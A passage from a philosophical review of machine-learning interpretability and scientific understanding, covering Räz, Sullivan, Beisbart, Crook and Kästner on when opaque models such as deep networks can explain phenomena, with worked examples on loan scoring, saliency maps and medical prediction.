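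Each weight has a plain meaning, such as that another thousand of debt lowers the score by two points. The contributions add up, so Maria can think about her debt without considering her income. The same change has the same effect for everyone, so anyone who knows how the score changes near Maria's application knows how it changes everywhere. With two inputs, the function is a plane that people can draw.

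A small decision tree is also easy to understand, but for different reasons. Suppose it gives 30 points to anyone with more than €8,000 of debt. Everyone else gets 60 points if they earn more than €25,000, and 35 if they don't. Maria again scores 30, and extra income wouldn't change that, but it could raise the score of someone with €5,000 of debt from 35 to 60. So the tree's behaviour near one applicant reveals little about how it treats others. People have to start from the top and see how it divides up all the applicants, which they can do only if the tree is small.

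Räz concludes that no single mathematical property makes both models easy to understand. The tree's function isn't linear, for instance, and its scores jump from one value to another.

He then looks at two kinds of model that are more general but keep some of these advantages. One of them, the generalised additive model, replaces the fixed weights with curves, so income might matter a lot up to €50,000 and hardly at all beyond that. The contributions still add up, and people can plot each curve separately.

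The other kind, called MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), also lets the effect of one input depend on another. One of its terms might multiply how far income is above €30,000 by how far debt is below €10,000, both in thousands of euros. For someone who earns €40,000 and owes €5,000, this gives 10 × 5 = 50. For Maria it gives 10 × 0 = 0, so a raise would add nothing to this term. To keep track of such terms, people can sort them by how many inputs they involve and plot those with only one or two.

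Räz finds that a model generally becomes harder to understand as it gets more inputs, grows larger, and has more complicated curves and interactions between inputs. Deep networks do badly on all four counts. But he doesn't think these can be combined into one overall score, because a small decision tree can have quite high-order interactions and still be easy to follow.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks aren't. Räz agrees with him that a linear model with very many inputs is hard to grasp. Lipton also objects that linear models are sensitive to which inputs the modeller includes. Räz accepts this too, but sets it aside because he sees it as a problem about the model's relation to the world.

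But that problem matters to Maria. If the weight on debt dropped from 2 to 0.5 when the bank added rent to the formula, "two points per thousand of debt" would still describe the old formula correctly, but it would be a poor reason for refusing her a loan.

Räz also answers Krishnan's complaint that interpretability lacks a precise meaning. Mathematicians need different methods to prove different theorems, he says, but they can check whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, people can say clearly what they understand about a decision tree or a linear model without one definition that covers both. His answer is convincing for the four kinds of model he examines. But nobody can yet say as clearly what there is to understand about deep networks, and Räz expects them to require other methods.

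### Statistical and mathematical explanations

Some questions are about deep networks in general. One is why many networks with enough parameters to memorise their training examples still do well on new data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tried to explain this in 2017 with information bottleneck theory. As Buijsman describes it in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, a network first stores more and more information about its inputs, then later in training discards much of it while losing as little as possible of what it needs for its predictions. This leaves fewer irrelevant details of the training examples that could mislead it on new ones.

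Beisbart and Räz note that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby don't call this "interpretability", and advise philosophers to look beyond the label. Räz had connected the information bottleneck theory to Wesley Salmon's 1971 account of statistical explanation. On Salmon's account, one explains a default by dividing borrowers into groups until no further fact changes the probability of default within a group. If only income and debt make a difference, one groups them by income and debt, not by first name. Räz showed that the coarsest such division amounts to what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the prediction and nothing else. The information bottleneck is a looser version, in which the network may lose some accuracy in exchange for a shorter summary.

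If the theory is right, the success of deep networks has a kind of explanation that philosophers already know. But Räz wrote in 2024 that there was no satisfactory explanation of why these networks do so well on new data.

Buijsman criticises the survey for calling deep networks mathematical models without giving an account of them in terms of mathematical explanation. He regards a machine learning system as an abstract object that computers run, so strictly speaking nothing inside it causes anything. People can still ask how its output would change if its input changed. Räz's 2024 chapter does discuss mathematical explanations, so the gap does not extend to all of his work.

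One of Buijsman's examples, a theorem about fairness, is directly relevant to the regulator's job. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. In both groups, the bank's network approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't. It therefore approves 72 + 2 = 74 people in group A but only 45 + 5 = 50 in group B.

The regulator may ask why the approval rates differ when the network seems to treat good and bad payers alike in both groups. We can answer her without inspecting the weights. A smaller share of group B would repay, so any model that approves good payers at the same rate in both groups, and bad payers at the same rate in both groups, will have different overall approval rates for the two groups, unless it approves good and bad payers at the same rate, which would make it useless. The arithmetic doesn't explain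 why the groups differ in repayment, which is a question about the borrowers, not the model.

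## Can scientists understand the world with a model they do not understand?

Scientists use deep networks to study diseases, the weather and much else. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that they can learn why something happens from a model even if its own workings puzzle them. When a model fails to give understanding, she says, the main reason is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what they use it to study.

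Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reconstruct her view as two theses. The negative thesis is that scientists who want to understand a phenomenon with a model don't need to understand the model better than they do now. The positive thesis is that they need a suitable link between the model and the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart dispute only the negative thesis.

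### Sullivan's case

The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One program can compute it by keeping a running product, while another first computes the factorial of 3 in the same way it computes any factorial, then multiplies by 4. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials can ignore which program computes them, provided the answers are right. Sullivan calls this an "implementation black box" and considers it harmless.

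She thinks the same holds for Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two types of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and this continues until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, although each coin would tolerate being in a minority. Scientists can learn from the model how mild preferences *could* segregate a city without following individual coins. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of a real city also requires evidence about why people there move, which researchers gathered only many years later.

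Sullivan grants that scientists would learn little from a network if they knew only its inputs and outputs. But they also know how its makers trained and tested it, and have tools that indicate which parts of an input affected the output.

She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a lot about how melanoma looks, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

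Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network may therefore be tracking doctors' decisions as well as disease, and Sullivan thinks it gives less understanding than the melanoma network.

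The last model guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the model also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, and other evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the model gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

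The comparison supports her claim that the link matters. As Räz and Beisbart point out, it doesn't show that understanding the model is irrelevant. Someone who gives three plants the same light and different amounts of water may learn whether water matters, but not whether light does.

### Is a network like a factorial routine?

Anyone who knows what a factorial is has a short rule that gives the right answer for every input. Räz and Beisbart argue that nobody has such a rule for a network that reads handwritten digits. The standard data set contains 70,000 labelled images, while about 10^236 black-and-white images are possible. Only a tiny share of the possible images look like digits, but even those are far too many for people to label.

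So people cannot write down the function they want the network to compute. They also know the function it actually computes only by running it, because that function is so complex that researchers sometimes can't anticipate how a slight change to an image will affect the output.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel uses "functional transparency" to mean knowing which algorithm a program carries out. She distinguishes it from knowing how the code carries out the algorithm and from knowing how the program ran on particular hardware and data. Räz and Beisbart say that deep networks lack functional transparency. Schelling's model has it because he chose the rule, and the rule expresses a simple story about people who move when their group is clearly outnumbered. A deep network's rules come from training and involve too many parameters for anyone to sum up.

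Creel also notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that does the training and one that results from it. Modellers know the training algorithm well, and Sullivan relies on this when she says they have a general idea of how the finished model works. Räz and Beisbart disagree with her partly because they are asking about the resulting algorithm.

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics, Sullivan says that scientists must know an algorithm's general goal but often needn't know how it achieves that goal. But two networks with the same goal can differ in ways that matter. One might tell wolves from dogs by the shape of the snout and another by snow in the background, a problem Sullivan mentions. Unlike two ways of computing a factorial, these networks may give different answers for a dog in the snow.

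### What saliency maps can reveal

Sullivan expects saliency maps to catch such problems. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. It is a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Räz and Beisbart object that the map therefore shows only how the network responds to that image and very similar ones.

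Suppose a network multiplies the brightness of two pixels, A and B, to get a score. If A is 1 and B is 0, a small change to B alters the score but a small change to A does not, so the map highlights only B. If the values are swapped, it highlights only A. Neither map reveals the multiplication. A few more maps would reveal it, but Räz and Beisbart think that a realistic network might require a huge number.

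They also doubt that the maps are reliable even for single images. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed tests in which researchers scramble either the network's weights or the training data and check whether the maps change. A map that looks the same afterwards can't be showing what the network learned, and some widely used methods failed these tests.

That result covers particular methods and doesn't discredit saliency maps in general, but later research has added to the doubts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, cite a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues on whether such explanations can expose misleading correlations that nobody suspected. They also cite a 2024 paper by Bilodeau and colleagues that proves impossibility theorems for methods that rank the importance of inputs. Sullivan, who has also become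 more critical, finds in *SIDEs* (2024) that leading methods of this kind simplify models in ways that fail as idealisations, and suggests remedies.

The maps can still reveal some faults. Sullivan reports in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the researchers who built the sexual-orientation network used them and found that it relied heavily on features such as makeup and hairstyle. This example also supports Räz and Beisbart's view, because the researchers discovered how weak the link was by learning more about the model.

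### Why do networks predict well?

The main objection depends on what "understanding" means. Räz and Beisbart find accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations, and suggestions for further research in Sullivan's examples. They agree that networks can help in these ways and add to objectual understanding, for instance by revealing correlations. If that is all Sullivan means, they find her negative thesis tenable but rather weak. They think it fails for explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a how-actually explanation.

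Räz and Beisbart also question whether Sullivan's examples include the right kind of how-possibly explanation. Sullivan says Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict many diseases from medical records. They answer that this is a fact about prediction and doesn't describe a possible cause of anyone's illness.

Their argument about explanatory understanding starts from the fact that nobody fully knows why deep networks do so well on new data. They rely on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), who randomly shuffled the labels on training images, so that a cat might be labelled "truck". The networks still learned the assigned labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet the same kind of network, trained on the correct labels, does well on new images. Zhang and colleagues argued that the standard theoretical measures could not account for the difference.

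Research since then has made progress but has not settled the matter, so the premise still seems to hold. In 2021 the same researchers still described a full mathematical account as challenging. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that mathematical limits on prediction error help explain why networks often do better on new data after training on more examples, but it describes these limits as loose.

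Räz and Beisbart infer that some networks may predict well for the wrong reasons. They cite a hospital model, which Sullivan also discusses, that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The prediction was accurate, but only because of how hospitals already treated such patients. Someone who used the model to understand pneumonia might conclude that asthma protects people.

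Beisbart and Räz hope that better theory would help. If mathematicians could prove that a network does well even in the worst case, the network probably wouldn't rely much on misleading correlations. This is perhaps the weakest step in the paper, since such proofs usually concern new cases from the same source as the training data. New patients at the same hospitals would get the same treatment as earlier ones, so a model could have a strong guarantee and still be misleading about asthma. The asthma example better supports the more modest claim that scientists need to know which features a particular network uses and how it uses them.

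Sullivan could call the asthma problem a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that finding out how a network combines features is finding out about the model itself. They add that better evidence about the link usually improves people's understanding of the model, and often vice versa, so Sullivan can't treat the two as independent. This seems right, though learning about the model doesn't always require looking inside it. A doctor could discover the asthma problem by running the model twice on the same patient's record, once with asthma and once without.

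### The defence of opaque models

No work on Sullivan's side answers these objections in detail. Her paper on inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis, went online in June 2022, two months before Räz and Beisbart's paper. Her *Do ML models represent their targets?* mentions Räz and Beisbart in half a sentence as disagreeing, then turns to another question.

Sullivan argues that a network can represent something it doesn't resemble if scientists know how to translate facts about the network into claims about the world. She compares networks to Schelling's checkerboard, which is nothing like a real city. Similarly, a photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours is still informative to anyone who knows how to convert them back. She allows that scientists may not know the translation for a network, and that opacity may start to matter at this point. This brings her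 close to Räz and Beisbart, who complain that scientists don't know which features a network uses.

In the paper on inductive risk, Sullivan also qualifies her original position. She argues that when an error could do more harm, scientists need both stronger evidence for the link and more transparency about how the model reaches its results. They need a lot of both for the sexual-orientation network, though they may need little for a digit reader.

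Perhaps Sullivan's best reply is that a model can lead scientists to an explanation without being one. She says that models are a means of understanding phenomena, and that most networks only suggest hypotheses, which other research must test. The melanoma network might pick up a visual pattern that dermatologists have never noticed, and they could investigate why it is associated with cancer. But to identify the pattern, they would first need to understand the model better.

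In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner defend the use of deep networks in neuroscience in reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta, who sees a trade-off between a model's predictive accuracy and the understanding it gives. They argue that how easy a model is to understand differs from how much it helps people understand the world. They don't discuss Räz and Beisbart.

In Crook and Kästner's toy example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two quantities, which he can do perfectly in his head, but it predicts badly. Alice's model has five quantities with different weights. She makes mistakes in the arithmetic and always leaves out the fifth quantity, yet her predictions are better. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better, although she understands her model less well than Bob understands his.

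The example shows that a perfectly understood model can be less useful than a partly understood one. But understanding in the example is judged by prediction, which Räz and Beisbart consider insufficient. Alice also knows what her quantities stand for, while people often don't know what the units of a deep network stand for.

Crook and Kästner give a more persuasive example, the image classifier InceptionV1. Researchers found that the part of the network that detects curves has more than 50,000 parameters but carries out an algorithm they could describe in a few sentences. They understood it well enough to rebuild that part by hand. Other researchers noticed that some units in the network respond to much the same images as neurons in the visual system of macaques, and proposed using networks to generate hypotheses about those neurons. This is good evidence that a complex model can contribute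 to understanding, but it does not support Sullivan's negative thesis, because these researchers first had to work out what the network was doing.

### When would a network explain a thunderstorm?

Beisbart returned to the subject without Räz in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). He begins with a "simple setting", in which a scientist with little knowledge of the subject matter trains an ordinary network and uses it to predict, say, a thunderstorm tomorrow. He asks under what conditions she would understand why the thunderstorm occurs.

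Since philosophers disagree about explanation, he looks for conditions that many of them could accept. The scientist must have an explanation that is correct, at least in central respects, and contains no irrelevant information. She must accept it and have good reasons for doing so. She must also be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened if the air had been drier.

She already has difficulty explaining the thunderstorm. She can say that the atmosphere is in a certain state now and that its later state depends on this one in the way the network computes, and the thunderstorm follows from these two premises. But an explanation also needs something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and she can't tell whether the network's function contains one. Programmers of ordinary weather simulations know that their models do, because they put in the laws of fluid motion.

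Researchers sometimes find a law in a network. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained one on the orbits of the planets and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed it to represent forces between bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary networks do not easily count as representations of their targets and that building theory into their architecture can help.

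If the scientist can't state an explanation, she can hardly meet the other conditions. She may believe that the network contains the right explanation, much as someone can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the location himself. But she can't reason from an explanation she doesn't have. If she runs the network often enough to develop a feel for its predictions, Beisbart grants her some objectual understanding. If she lets the network draw the inferences for her, he thinks the understanding belongs to her and the computer together, but he is asking what humans understand on their own.

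He concludes that scientists in the simple setting typically don't meet the conditions. He bases this on what they usually know about their networks, not on a survey of cases. He also allows a possible exception, because a network that predicted successfully across an extremely broad range of cases would probably have to track the relevant laws or causes. He thinks present networks are too narrow for this. That claim is more convincing for a weather network than for a large language model.

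Outside the simple setting, Beisbart is more optimistic. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) ran a machine learning model of the Earth's temperature with and without human influence on the climate. The model, which was not a deep network, reproduced the observed warming only when human influence was included, which suggests that human activity is at least a partial cause. The method works only if the model gets the correlation right and no other relevant cause changes at the same time, and researchers need prior knowledge to judge whether these conditions hold. It also identifies one cause but not the mechanism. However, Beisbart notes that researchers don't need detailed knowledge of the model's inner workings, which is a substantial concession to Sullivan.

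Beisbart thus still holds, as in 2022, that scientists need to know more about a network to gain explanatory understanding from its prediction, but he is now more open to other ways of learning from it. He also has a better argument for this requirement. In 2022 the main obstacle was that nobody could explain why networks predict well. Now the main obstacle is that scientists don't know whether a given network contains an explanation, and they might still not know even if they had a complete theory of why networks succeed. Good evidence that the network tracks real correlations wouldn't settle the question either, so Beisbart denies that the problem is simply link uncertainty.

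Knowing what the network does would still not be enough. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly reliable model leaves open whether the world works in the same way. A meteorologist might know exactly how a network predicts thunderstorms and have years of correct forecasts, but she would still need independent theory or experiments to show that storms form in the same way. Sullivan was right to insist on such evidence. Räz and Beisbart can agree, since they never claimed that understanding the model was sufficient.
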